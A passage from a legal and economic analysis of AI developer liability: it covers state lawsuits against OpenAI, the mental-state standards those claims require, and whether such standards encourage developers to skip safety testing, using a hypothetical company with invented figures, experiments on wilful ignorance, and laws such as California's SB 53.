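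### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and much of its complaint is about what Altman told colleagues. In December 2022, he allegedly assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. When the directors asked for proof, they found that the panel had not approved some of those features. At the same meeting, he allegedly failed to mention a product release that had not completed a required safety review.

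These allegations are more useful than Altman's remarks about the end of the world because documents can show which features the panel had approved and what he had seen. But they concern missed procedures rather than a known danger, and Florida would have to connect them to the harm its residents suffered from later models.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states cite whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that OpenAI should be aware of the dangers and has released one model after another without enough testing. Iowa's suit has a separate count about the testing of autonomous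 agents.

In a case about misleading claims, the useful comparison is between what a company told the public and what its staff told each other. An evaluation showing that a safeguard often fails would hurt the company's defense if it was advertising that safeguard at the time, even if nobody at the company expected a death.

### Which claims require a guilty mind

The plaintiffs use words such as "willful" and "reckless" freely, but most of their claims do not depend on them.

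| Suit | Main claims | Where state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition | Not required for compensation, but required for punitive damages |
| California | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Not required for unfair competition, though willfulness can raise the penalty; disputed for nuisance |
| Public Citizen | Unfair competition | Not required |
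| Eight states | Mainly deceptive or unfair business practices | Varies by state and remedy |
| Florida | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, nuisance, gross negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation | Required for the last two, and for civil penalties in a weak form |

The developer's state of mind matters most in Florida's suit against OpenAI, which includes claims of fraudulent misrepresentation and gross negligence (National Law Review, 2026). To prove fraudulent misrepresentation, the state generally has to show that OpenAI knew its statements were false. Gross negligence in Florida requires awareness of a clear danger and conscious disregard of the consequences, which is close to recklessness.

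The same suit shows that proving a "willful" violation may not require proving actual knowledge. Florida's consumer protection statute sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for a willful violation, which it defines to include cases where the company knew or "should have known" that it was misleading consumers or treating them unfairly. Constructive knowledge is therefore enough. Arizona's consumer fraud statute defines the word in much the same way. In Iowa, the attorney general can usually get an injunction against a deceptive practice without proving that the company knew its claims were false. The words "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct", quoted in the headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026), are thus a poor guide to what the states will have to prove.

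California's unfair-competition law does not require intent either, but it requires judges to consider willfulness when setting civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation. The mental state required for public nuisance is less settled. Negligence is generally enough, but in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court based liability for lead paint on proof that companies had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. The court accepted circumstantial evidence of what the companies had known decades earlier. OpenAI may argue that California must likewise prove actual knowledge. The state could answer that the paint companies were liable for a product that other people had applied, whereas OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack.

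There is little case law on how these claims apply to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in a lawsuit that a mother brought against the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what the company had known. The parties later agreed to settle. Many of the private suits against OpenAI are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California, where discovery could show whether the allegations about OpenAI's testing are accurate.

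## Whether these standards reward testing or ignorance

The main objection to making liability depend on what a developer knew is that a self-interested company may prefer not to run a test that can create the evidence that makes it liable. The Raine family, for example, can cite GPT-4o's lower score in long conversations only because OpenAI ran that test and published the result.

### The argument for staying ignorant

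Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied when liability gives people a reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his finding that strict liability leads a company to gather as much information as is best for society. The company pays for the harm whether or not it foresaw the danger, so it gains nothing by not looking. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule.

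Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that Shavell wrongly assumes victims can get the information they need from someone else. A person who develops cancer after exposure to a chemical needs research showing that the chemical can cause cancer. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, partly because it may be the only one that knows exactly what is in the product. If it does none, probably nobody will, and the victim will have no case, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

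Wagner also describes a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art research if only later science could have revealed the danger. Others do not, and plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue. A manufacturer whose testing falls slightly short loses the defense, and plaintiffs can use its own test results against it. Wagner concludes that ignorance is often the rational choice for manufacturers, and reports that over 80% of the chemicals then in commerce had no toxicity research.

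Wagner also distinguishes what scientists cannot find out from what a company has chosen not to find out. It would take about six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, so nobody runs that experiment. Ordinary animal studies are feasible, but manufacturers often skip them. Courts make the victim bear both kinds of uncertainty. Northfold's victims face both because nobody can ethically test whether volunteers could use the model to kill people, and Northfold did not run the six-week study it could have run.

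*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) considers chatbots that defame people or help with crimes, and warns that developers may avoid asking what their models say or why if liability requires recklessness or worse. Fixing a model can also be risky, because retraining it to stop giving a particular kind of harmful answer leaves evidence that the developer knew about the problem. Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but they do not cover tests or repairs made before the injury.

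Ramakrishnan thinks these incentives affect dangerous products generally but may be especially strong in AI. A company's research can help a plaintiff prove that its product caused the harm. It can also show that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have a reason to test anyway, because regulators can demand information or order recalls. He thinks AI developers face no comparable regime, although society relies heavily on them to find their own models' risks. He does not assume that they are purely selfish, but he sees no reason to think they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

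Regulation, like liability, can reward ignorance if it applies only to dangers a company has already found. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental laws failed to require companies to assess the harm they might do, and imposed additional regulation on companies that assessed it.

### Putting numbers on Northfold's choice

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to skip a test might be. In variant A, suppose the chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance that the finished model is dangerous. The study costs $2 million. If it finds the capability, Northfold can remove the danger with safeguards that cost $30 million. A dangerous model released without them causes an average of $200 million in harm, a figure that takes into account that probably nobody will use it in an attack.

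Running the study, and adding the safeguards if necessary, costs 2 + 0.1 × 30 = $5 million on average. It prevents 0.1 × 200 = $20 million of harm, so society is $15 million better off. Adding the safeguards without a study would cost $30 million, which is more than the harm they would prevent on average. The study is valuable because it lets Northfold spend the $30 million only when the safeguards are needed.

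If the company is liable only for dangers it actually knew about, it saves $5 million by skipping the study and takes on no extra liability.

Suppose there is a chance *q* that a court would make Northfold pay compensation for releasing a dangerous model untested. Skipping the study then costs the company *q* × $20 million on average. Running it is cheaper if *q* is above 25%.

Real safeguards are imperfect. If they leave 10% of the harm and Northfold has to pay for it, testing costs another 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = $2 million. If the test record also leads to punitive damages averaging twice the remaining harm, that adds $4 million. The last row of the table assumes a court would also award punitive damages of twice the harm against a company that had skipped the study.

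| Assumptions | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing if courts always penalize it | Chance of a penalty needed to make testing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards remove all the harm | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Safeguards leave 10%, and the company pays for it | $7 million | $20 million | 35% |
| The same, plus punitive damages for the company that tested | $11 million | $20 million | 55% |
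| The same, plus punitive damages for the company that did not test | $11 million | $60 million | 18% |

Punitive damages therefore discourage testing only if they fall more heavily on companies that tested. The 55% figure is also probably too pessimistic, because it depends on jurors often finding conscious disregard by a company that had looked for the danger and spent $30 million on reducing it.

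### Which assumptions matter most

The first three rows follow one formula. Let *c* be the cost of the study, *p* the chance of danger, *m* the cost of the safeguards and *H* the harm from a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards leave a share *r* of the harm, and punitive damages average *k* times that remainder, Northfold tests when

*q* > *c*/(*pH*) + *m*/*H* + *r*(1 + *k*)

In the third row, the terms on the right are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. The last term, which reflects what Northfold might still owe after fixing the model, makes up more than half of the threshold. Doubling the cost of the study would raise the threshold by only ten percentage points. But if the safeguards left 30% of the harm instead of 10%, the threshold would exceed 100%. Northfold would then skip the study even if courts penalized every untested release, although running it would leave society $9 million better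 off.

The calculation also leaves out sales lost by delaying the launch. If a six-week delay cost Northfold $10 million in sales, the threshold in the first row would rise from 25% to 75%. Most of those customers might buy a competitor's model instead, in which case society would lose much less than Northfold. A company racing a competitor may therefore skip a study that is clearly worth running for society, even if it doesn't fear the results.

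Other assumptions are that the study is always right, that Northfold cares only about its average costs, and that it can pay any damages in full. If a disaster would bankrupt the company, the threat of liability is weaker than calculated here.

### How willful blindness and recklessness change the incentive

Willful blindness would hardly affect Northfold's decision here, because 10% is not a high probability. If the chief executive put the chance of danger at 70%, the study and any safeguards would cost an average of 2 + 0.7 × 30 = $23 million, while an untested release would cause an average of $140 million of harm. A 17% chance of having to pay for that harm would be enough to persuade her to run the study. But she could still cite the launch date as her reason for cancelling it.

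The doctrine is thus most useful against companies that are already fairly sure of the answer, for whom a test is less valuable. At 70%, Northfold could sensibly add the safeguards without testing, so the study would save only $7 million, reducing the cost from $30 million to $23 million. At 10%, the study's benefit is $15 million.

Recklessness fits the 10% case better, but it usually requires awareness of the risk. Northfold could have avoided that awareness by never asking its biologists to try the early version, since without their memo it would have known of little risk to disregard. A company that fears both doctrines may stop asking questions well before anyone proposes a formal evaluation.

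Henderson and colleagues suggest that courts could weaken this incentive by applying willful blindness more broadly, or by accepting a developer's general knowledge that models can produce harmful output. The U.S. Supreme Court's decisions in *Global-Tech* and *Taamneh* make both changes look unlikely, except in defamation and similar claims, where the rules differ.

A recklessness standard also affects companies differently depending on what they would do with a bad result. A company that would release the model anyway has a strong incentive not to test, because testing could only make its recklessness easier to prove. A company that would respond by adding safeguards has much less to fear from testing.

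### How negligence and strict liability change the incentive

A negligence standard removes most of the legal benefit of ignoring early warnings, because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have found out. Victims must still prove carelessness and causation. If they had a 75% chance of proving that Northfold should have run the study and, if they succeeded, a 60% chance of proving that the failure to run it caused the harm, *q* would be 45%. Northfold would then run the study under the assumptions in the first two rows of the table, but not the third.

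If courts applied negligence perfectly, companies might even test too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute this point to another 1992 paper, by Shavell and Louis Kaplow. Suppose that the safeguards leave 10% of the harm, and that courts hold every careless company liable but excuse any company that tested and added the safeguards. Testing would save Northfold the $20 million it would otherwise owe, but the safeguards have an expected cost of $3 million, so it would pay up to $17 million for the study. The study is worth only $15 million to society, because victims would still bear $2 million of harm. Too little testing seems a much more likely problem for AI than too much, given how hard it is to prove that a missing test mattered.

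Strict liability removes this discrepancy by making Northfold pay for the remaining $2 million. The study is then worth $15 million both to the company and to society, which is Shavell's result. That result depends on victims being able to prove that the model caused their injuries, which strict liability still requires. If they could prove this in only 30% of cases without a test, skipping the study would cost Northfold $6 million on average. Running it would cost $7 million if the results made causation easy to prove. Northfold would again skip the study, as Wagner predicts.

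Her argument may apply less strongly to AI than to chemicals. She writes about illnesses that may appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes, and she accepts that immediate injuries are usually easier to trace. If an attacker uses Northfold's model through its own interface, the conversations may show what help he received. Experts can also run the missing study afterwards. A claim that years of talking to a chatbot damaged someone's mental health would be much more like a claim about a toxic chemical.

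Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Victims would still want evidence of wrongdoing, because it could bring punitive damages and persuade jurors to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but companies might then take too little care. He thinks evidence that a model can cause harm hurts a company more under strict liability, because the company cannot reply that it was careful, while evidence that it ignored a danger hurts it more under negligence.

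Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can also make ignorance more attractive. Suppose Northfold is strictly liable and can insure an untested model for $20 million, the expected harm. If the safeguards cost $170 million instead of $30 million, testing would still be slightly cheaper on average, at $2 million + 0.1 × $170 million = $19 million. But testing would have a 10% chance of leading to a total cost of $172 million, and a cautious company might prefer the fixed premium. An insurer could prevent this by refusing to cover a model until the company had tested it.

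### Why a developer might prefer an open release

A developer can also make causation harder to prove by releasing a model openly. Ramakrishnan imagines a criminal using an open model for a cyberattack. The victims may never be able to show which model he used, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep records. Open release may therefore cost the developer less in liability, even though it is riskier.

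Suppose Northfold has not tested its model, and victims have a 60% chance of proving causation after a closed release but 10% after an open one. Suppose also that an open release raises the harm from a dangerous model from $200 million to $300 million, because nobody can monitor or recall it. Under strict liability, Northfold would expect to pay 0.1 × 200 × 0.6 = $12 million for a closed release and 0.1 × 300 × 0.1 = $3 million for an open one. An open release would therefore reduce Northfold's expected liability by $9 million while increasing expected harm by $10 million.

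Negligence reduces that saving because jurors may consider the open release itself careless. If they would find Northfold negligent 75% of the time after a closed release and 90% after an open one, it would expect to pay $9 million after a closed release and $2.7 million after an open one, a saving of $6.3 million. Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence discourages open release more than strict liability does, but in this example Northfold still saves money by choosing the dangerous option. Judges could shrink the saving further by requiring less proof of causation when a developer has plainly been careless.

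### Testing as evidence of care

A company that tests its models can use the records in its defence. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a claim about dangerous misaligned behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raine family, for example, OpenAI cited mental health tests that GPT-4o had passed, which a developer that had skipped testing could not do.

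Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence standard lets a company's lawyers argue persuasively to executives that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection against ruinous damages. Lawyers cannot make that argument under strict liability, so decisions may be left to people who think less about legal risk.

The value of this defence is clearest when a test misses a danger. Suppose Northfold's study detects only 80% of dangerous models, and the safeguards work perfectly when Northfold adds them. On average, the study and safeguards cost 2 + 0.08 × 30 = $4.4 million, and the missed dangers cause another $4 million of harm. Northfold will test when *q* is above 22% if courts excuse it for dangers that a careful study missed, but only when *q* is above 42% if it must pay for those too. A court that wants companies to test should therefore not treat every missed danger as proof of carelessness.

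The law should not excuse every test either. If any test were a defence, Northfold could run a study with only eight volunteers and rely on a reassuring result. Henderson and colleagues propose a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it follows agreed best practices. Their proposal concerns harmful speech, but a similar rule for dangerous capabilities could bring Northfold's threshold back towards 25% if the required study were good enough to find the danger. Henderson and colleagues also warn that a negligence standard may lead developers to spend money on disclaimers instead of making their models safer.

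### Customers and reputation

Customers may reward a developer for testing even if courts do not. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy a model without seeing its test results. Suppose a good result would win Northfold $4 million of business, while a bad one would lose it $20 million if it became public. With a 10% chance of a bad result, testing would bring in 0.9 × $4 million − 0.1 × $20 million = $1.6 million on average and lower the threshold in the first row from 25% to 17%. But if a bad result would lose Northfold $60 million, testing would lose it $2.4 million on average and raise the threshold to 37%.

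Ramakrishnan emphasises the second possibility, arguing that fear of bad publicity already discourages companies from investigating their products and that lawsuits discourage them further. A company can sometimes avoid the publicity by fixing the problem quietly. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) observe that firms do not want to reveal unfavourable information about product risks, although consumers could use that information to choose products and use them safely. Customers who notice that a developer publishes only good results may treat its silence as a warning.

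Customers also care most about dangers to themselves. A bank has good reason to ask whether an AI agent might leak its clients' data, but less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the victims would probably not be its clients.

### When outsiders run the test

Ignorance protects a developer only while nobody else finds the danger. Wagner similarly says her argument about chemicals holds only if the manufacturer thinks nobody else is likely to do the research. If an independent evaluator sends Northfold a report showing that its model helps beginners make weapons, management can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

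Victims could also use an outsider's report to show what the model can do. A company that expects this has less to lose by testing first, and it could then fix the problem before anyone gets hurt. A good chance of outside discovery raises *q* in the calculation.

This works only if outsiders can examine the model properly. Ramakrishnan notes that evaluators have a strong incentive not to offend the developers they depend on for access. Evaluators may also be given only the version that refuses dangerous requests. Open weights solve both problems, but they also give criminals the same access to the model.

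## What experiments and other industries show about chosen ignorance

The economic argument for staying ignorant assumes that people avoid information when knowing it would put them at a disadvantage. Experimenters have tested this on thousands of people, usually with a few dollars at stake. Other researchers have studied how ordinary people judge someone who chose not to know, and how companies behave when regulators offer leniency to those that confess.

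### Not looking, for the sake of a dollar

The standard experiment on chosen ignorance is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and their choice also decided what a stranger received. In the first version, they could see that taking $6 would give the stranger $1 and taking $5 would give the stranger $5. About 74% took the $5.

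In the second version, the experimenters hid the stranger's payments. Taking $6 was equally likely to cost the stranger $4, as before, or to give the stranger the full $5. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but 44% never did. Among those for whom taking $6 would in fact cost the stranger $4, only 37% chose the fair option. Many people in the first version seem to have shared because they could not avoid knowing what they were doing, rather than because they wanted the stranger to have the money.

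Some participants may have stayed ignorant because clicking a button took effort and they wanted to finish sooner. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ruled out this explanation by making participants open one of two folders, labelled "reveal" and "do not reveal". They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had been selfish. About 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 people made these decisions, so the figures are imprecise, but the pattern matches the original experiment.

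*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, supports this with a much larger sample of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it.

The rate of chosen ignorance varies widely with the setting. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) pooled 14 studies and found that 45% of 3,332 participants had stayed ignorant, with rates in individual studies ranging from 16% to 73%. The rate was about two-thirds in a more recent experiment, *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*. The effect did not appear in *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*, perhaps because people who see little wrong in taking the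 biggest bribe do not need an excuse. Similarly, a developer may not need an excuse if all its competitors skip the same test.

Some of the conditions that Grossman and Hua identify exist in AI companies. People are more likely to stay ignorant when they are short of time or when information is harder to get. Defaults matter too. In one of Grossman's earlier experiments, ignorance became much less common when participants had to choose between knowing and not knowing, and rarer still when they would see the information unless they declined it. This is a reason to hope that safety frameworks change behaviour even when nobody enforces them. If a framework includes an evaluation before every release, an executive who prefers not to know the result has to cancel it.

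### Excuse, indecision or inattention

Vu argues in an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, that at least some of the ignorance is deliberate. Participants who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to share than those the experimenters had simply told. If the participants who didn't look had only been distracted or confused, the two groups should have been equally generous.

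tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, think researchers have read too much into the selfish choices of people who did not look. Someone who does not know what the stranger will get has no reason to turn down an extra dollar, so even pure inattention would make people look selfish.

One study tested 878 online participants on three kinds of decision. In the first, participants divided money between themselves and a charity, and 23% left the charity's payment hidden. In the second, they divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain personally, but 20% still did not look. In the third, one option was better for a charity and worse for nobody, so participants had no difficult choice to avoid, and 13% did not look.

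The researchers then compared each person's decisions. Of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only about 21% behaved as if they wanted an excuse. These people looked in the other two tasks, and shared when they could see the consequences but kept the money when they could avoid seeing them. A third of the ignorant choices came from people who never looked in any task, which suggests inattention. These figures are estimates, because motives have to be inferred from behaviour. Fewer people also stayed ignorant in this study than in most others.

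The finding is a reason for courts not to infer too much from a missing test. American willful blindness requires that the defendant acted in order to stay ignorant, and a developer may skip an evaluation for another reason, such as inattention. But inattention is a less plausible excuse for Northfold's chief executive, who cancelled a planned study, than for an online participant who earned about $7.

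These participants were individuals who decided alone, could get the information for free, and faced no lawsuit. A company has lawyers who may advise against creating a damaging record, which could make it more inclined to avoid knowledge. But it also has staff who run tests and may complain when management stops them. The experiments make chosen ignorance a realistic worry, but we cannot infer from them how often AI developers choose it.

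### A chief executive who did not read the study

*Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) uses a story much closer to Northfold's. In one version, a chief executive is deciding whether to launch a profitable fertilizer that might kill wildlife. A new study shows that it does. The chief executive's research report either gives the study's finding, mentions the study without its finding, or omits it entirely. The fertilizer goes on sale and the animals die.

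The researchers asked 201 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how responsible the chief executive was and how likely the chief executive had thought the harm was. The averages below are calculated from the paper's statistical model.

| What happened | Responsibility | Perceived belief that harm was likely |
|---|---|---|
| The report did not mention the study | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| The chief executive decided not to look at the study | 7.9 | 4.0 |
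| The report gave the study's finding | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| The chief executive decided to look at the study | 9.4 | 8.8 |

American law treats a willfully blind person as if they knew, but these participants put the chief executive who refused to look roughly halfway between one who knew and one who was ignorant by accident. Their judgment fits the view of some philosophers that the willfully blind often deserve less blame than those who know, though a survey of intuitions cannot show that this view is right.

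The table also suggests that people assigned the extra blame partly because they assumed anyone who refused to look must have suspected something. In a second experiment, with 395 people, the researchers controlled for this by stating that the ignorant chief executive thought the chance of harm was either 20% or 50%. The gap in responsibility between deliberate and accidental ignorance shrank from 1.7 points to 0.9. Participants also thought the chief executive who refused to look was more likely to have launched the product even with full knowledge. The gap shrank further in a third experiment, in which participants learned what the chief executive would have done.

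Raising the chief executive's estimate of the chance from 20% to 50% did not clearly change how responsible people thought the executive was. The estimate matters much more in law, because willful blindness requires belief in a high probability. Jurors who follow their intuitions may therefore treat a developer with only a modest suspicion as willfully blind.

Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023), in *Why blame the ostrich?*, found something similar in two experiments based on the *Jewell* drug-smuggling case. Participants thought deliberate ignorance partly satisfied the requirement of a guilty mind, but less fully than real knowledge did. They held deliberate ignorance against a defendant who suspected involvement in a crime, even if the suspicion was unreasonable or false. Some jurors might therefore want to convict Northfold of *knowingly* releasing a dangerous model even if the model turned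 out to be safe, although a court could not do so.

Other results would help a developer that has a good explanation for its ignorance. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews research in which people assigned less blame when the missing information was hard to get. They also judged an ignorant person less responsible for a bad outcome if that person had shown a wish to know. Northfold could therefore point to the length of its study. A developer that ran an honest evaluation and missed the danger can also expect more sympathy than one that ran none.

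### Whether jurors can tell knowledge from recklessness

In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Facebook's chief executive that the company's conduct was "in effect willful blindness" and "heedless and reckless". In a criminal trial, the difference between those descriptions could decide the verdict, and jurors have to distinguish them, usually with no training beyond the judge's instructions.

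*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary Americans can apply the *Model Penal Code*'s grades of culpability. Participants read 30 short stories about a man named John who causes harm, such as by dropping planks on a bike trail so that two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, in which John acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault, and each participant saw only one version of each story. The experiments involved 1,326 people, including those who took part in a preliminary check of how serious the harms seemed.

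In one experiment, 201 people had to pick which of the legal definitions in front of them matched John's state of mind.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so participants understood something about every category. Nine criminal law professors who sorted the same stories got 84% right, which suggests the stories were reasonably clear.

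Other participants rated how severely to punish John, on a scale from 0 to 9. They punished purposeful harm most, and negligent harm more than blameless harm, as the Code's drafters would have expected. But they punished knowing and reckless harm about equally. Without the definitions, their ratings for the two differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those they punished the reckless John more. Neither showing them the definitions nor letting them practise solved the problem.

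This distinction can greatly change a defendant's sentence. Shen and colleagues give the example of Colorado, where at the time a knowing killing carried a mandatory sentence of 16 to 48 years and a reckless one carried two to six years, with probation possible.

The experiment may exaggerate the confusion. Some of the reckless stories described John as realising that harm was "very likely" and going ahead anyway, which is close to knowledge. The reckless John also tended to choose explicitly to ignore the risk, and participants may have disliked him for it. In an earlier set of studies by Paul Robinson and John Darley, people did assign more liability for knowing conduct than for reckless conduct, but they read all the versions of a story together, which made the differences obvious. Unlike both groups of participants, real jurors can discuss the case with one another, but their job is harder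 because no witness tells them that the defendant was "practically certain" of anything.

Shen and colleagues asked only whether John knew that harm would result. In variant B, the dispute is more likely to be about whether Northfold knew an existing fact, that its model could help a novice make a weapon. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports six further studies on knowledge of facts, such as whether a courier knew that a briefcase contained drugs. With little or no training, people applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters had assumed. But they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment in situations where the law usually requires knowledge.

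This problem differs from confusion because jurors may understand that Northfold's chief executive only suspected the danger and still convict her of a knowing offense, believing that suspicion should be enough.

*Contrasting Guilty Minds* found that mock jurors were less likely to say a defendant acted "knowingly" when the instructions also mentioned acting "recklessly". Jurors who hear only one term may stretch it to cover a defendant they consider blameworthy. If prosecutors charged Northfold only with an offense that requires knowledge, its lawyers would therefore have good reason to ask the judge to explain recklessness too, even though recklessness would not be enough to convict.

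### Punishing a company for analysing a risk

These experiments concern people who knew too little about a risk or investigated it too late. Developers also have to consider how jurors will treat a company that studies a risk carefully and then accepts it. The Pinto litigation led many lawyers to think that a written comparison of lives and costs was the worst document a manufacturer could have.

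In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service a case about a company whose product had killed people, and varied whether the company had analysed the risk before selling it. The analysis compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. Doing the analysis did not protect the company, and tended to increase the punitive damages. Companies that put a higher value on each life could also fare worse, even though a higher value makes a company spend more on safety. Viscusi attributed this to jurors using the figure as a starting point for the award and feeling they had to exceed it to get the company's attention.

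If real jurors behave the same way, a developer that values each potential victim at $13 million might owe more in damages than one that used $1 million or never did the calculation. This would create a perverse incentive, because the developer using the higher figure would delay its launch in more cases.

The study is weaker evidence against testing, though. Viscusi's companies had measured a danger, priced a precaution and decided not to buy it, as Northfold does in variant B. A developer that finds a dangerous capability and then pays for safeguards gives jurors much less to be angry about. His participants also read a short summary and did not deliberate. A judge can also reduce an excessive award, as the trial judge did in *Grimshaw*.

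### The studies in the chemical companies' files

Evidence about real companies is harder to get because outsiders rarely learn what a company has chosen not to find out. An American amnesty for chemical makers gave outsiders an unusual view of what companies had learned but not reported.

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The law does not require companies to look for such information. In 1991, the agency suspected that companies were under-reporting and offered them the Compliance Audit Program. A company that searched its files and handed over what it should have reported would pay a fixed sum for each study, up to $1 million in total. Companies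 handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports.

The companies had done the research and kept the results, which is closer to the opposite of chosen ignorance. Some may have hidden alarming findings, while others may have misjudged the vague legal standard of "substantial risk". The amnesty also gave companies a reason to report doubtful cases. Once a company had reached the $1 million limit, reporting another study added nothing to its penalty, while leaving one out could lead to a full penalty later. The total number of studies reported is therefore a poor measure of how many serious dangers the companies had concealed.

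The amnesty still complicates Wagner's claim that ignorance is often rational for manufacturers, because companies had produced thousands of studies that victims could have used against them. They presumably needed some of this research to protect their workers or satisfy customers. AI developers are in a similar position, because the tests that reveal dangerous capabilities overlap with those they run to improve their models. For example, a company that sells a model to biologists has to find out how good the model is at biology.

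The greater danger with such companies may be that they withhold their results. An amnesty can lead them to disclose those results, but it would do nothing about variant A, where nobody ran the study.

### Whether lower penalties encourage companies to confess

In 1995, the EPA introduced a more permanent incentive, its Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules.

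Companies used the policy, but Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations they disclosed tended to be minor, such as missing paperwork, compared with those the agency found itself. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have disclosed the minor ones and kept quiet about the rest.

The threat of enforcement seems to matter as well as leniency. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. A lower penalty attracts only a company that thinks it might otherwise get caught. Something similar may have happened in AI in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed three past intrusions after the attack on Hugging Face. One example cannot show what caused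 the disclosure, but the industry was under much closer scrutiny by then.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short report that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and performed better environmentally than comparable facilities. Regulators also inspected them less, which Toffel and Short consider justified by the improvement. The researchers could not assign companies to disclose at random, so well-run companies may have been both more willing to disclose and more likely to improve anyway.

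These programmes depended on rules that AI developers often do not face. An environmental regulator can offer to reduce a fine because a permit or statute already defines the violation and inspectors might find it. If no law requires a developer to run a test or report its result, there is no fine to reduce. Then the developer's main legal worry is a private lawsuit, and a regulator's promise of leniency would not stop victims from using the disclosure in court.

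AI developers nonetheless publish many test results voluntarily, including some that embarrass them, such as GPT-4o's lower score in long conversations, so they do not seem to avoid all damaging knowledge. But they choose what to publish and when. OpenAI released the GPT-4o score along with the model that replaced it, when the old model's poor result also helped promote the new one.

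## Laws and bills that address untested or reckless release

Legislatures can make ignorance less rewarding by requiring developers to investigate their models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now do this to varying degrees. Legislatures can also make a developer liable without proof that anyone there knew of the danger, as several bills in Congress would.

### California's SB 53

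California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The act covers expert-level help with biological weapons. Ramakrishnan notes that it also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

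The act does not specify which tests a developer must run, so a company could comply with a framework that commits it to very little. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under the framework, including their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

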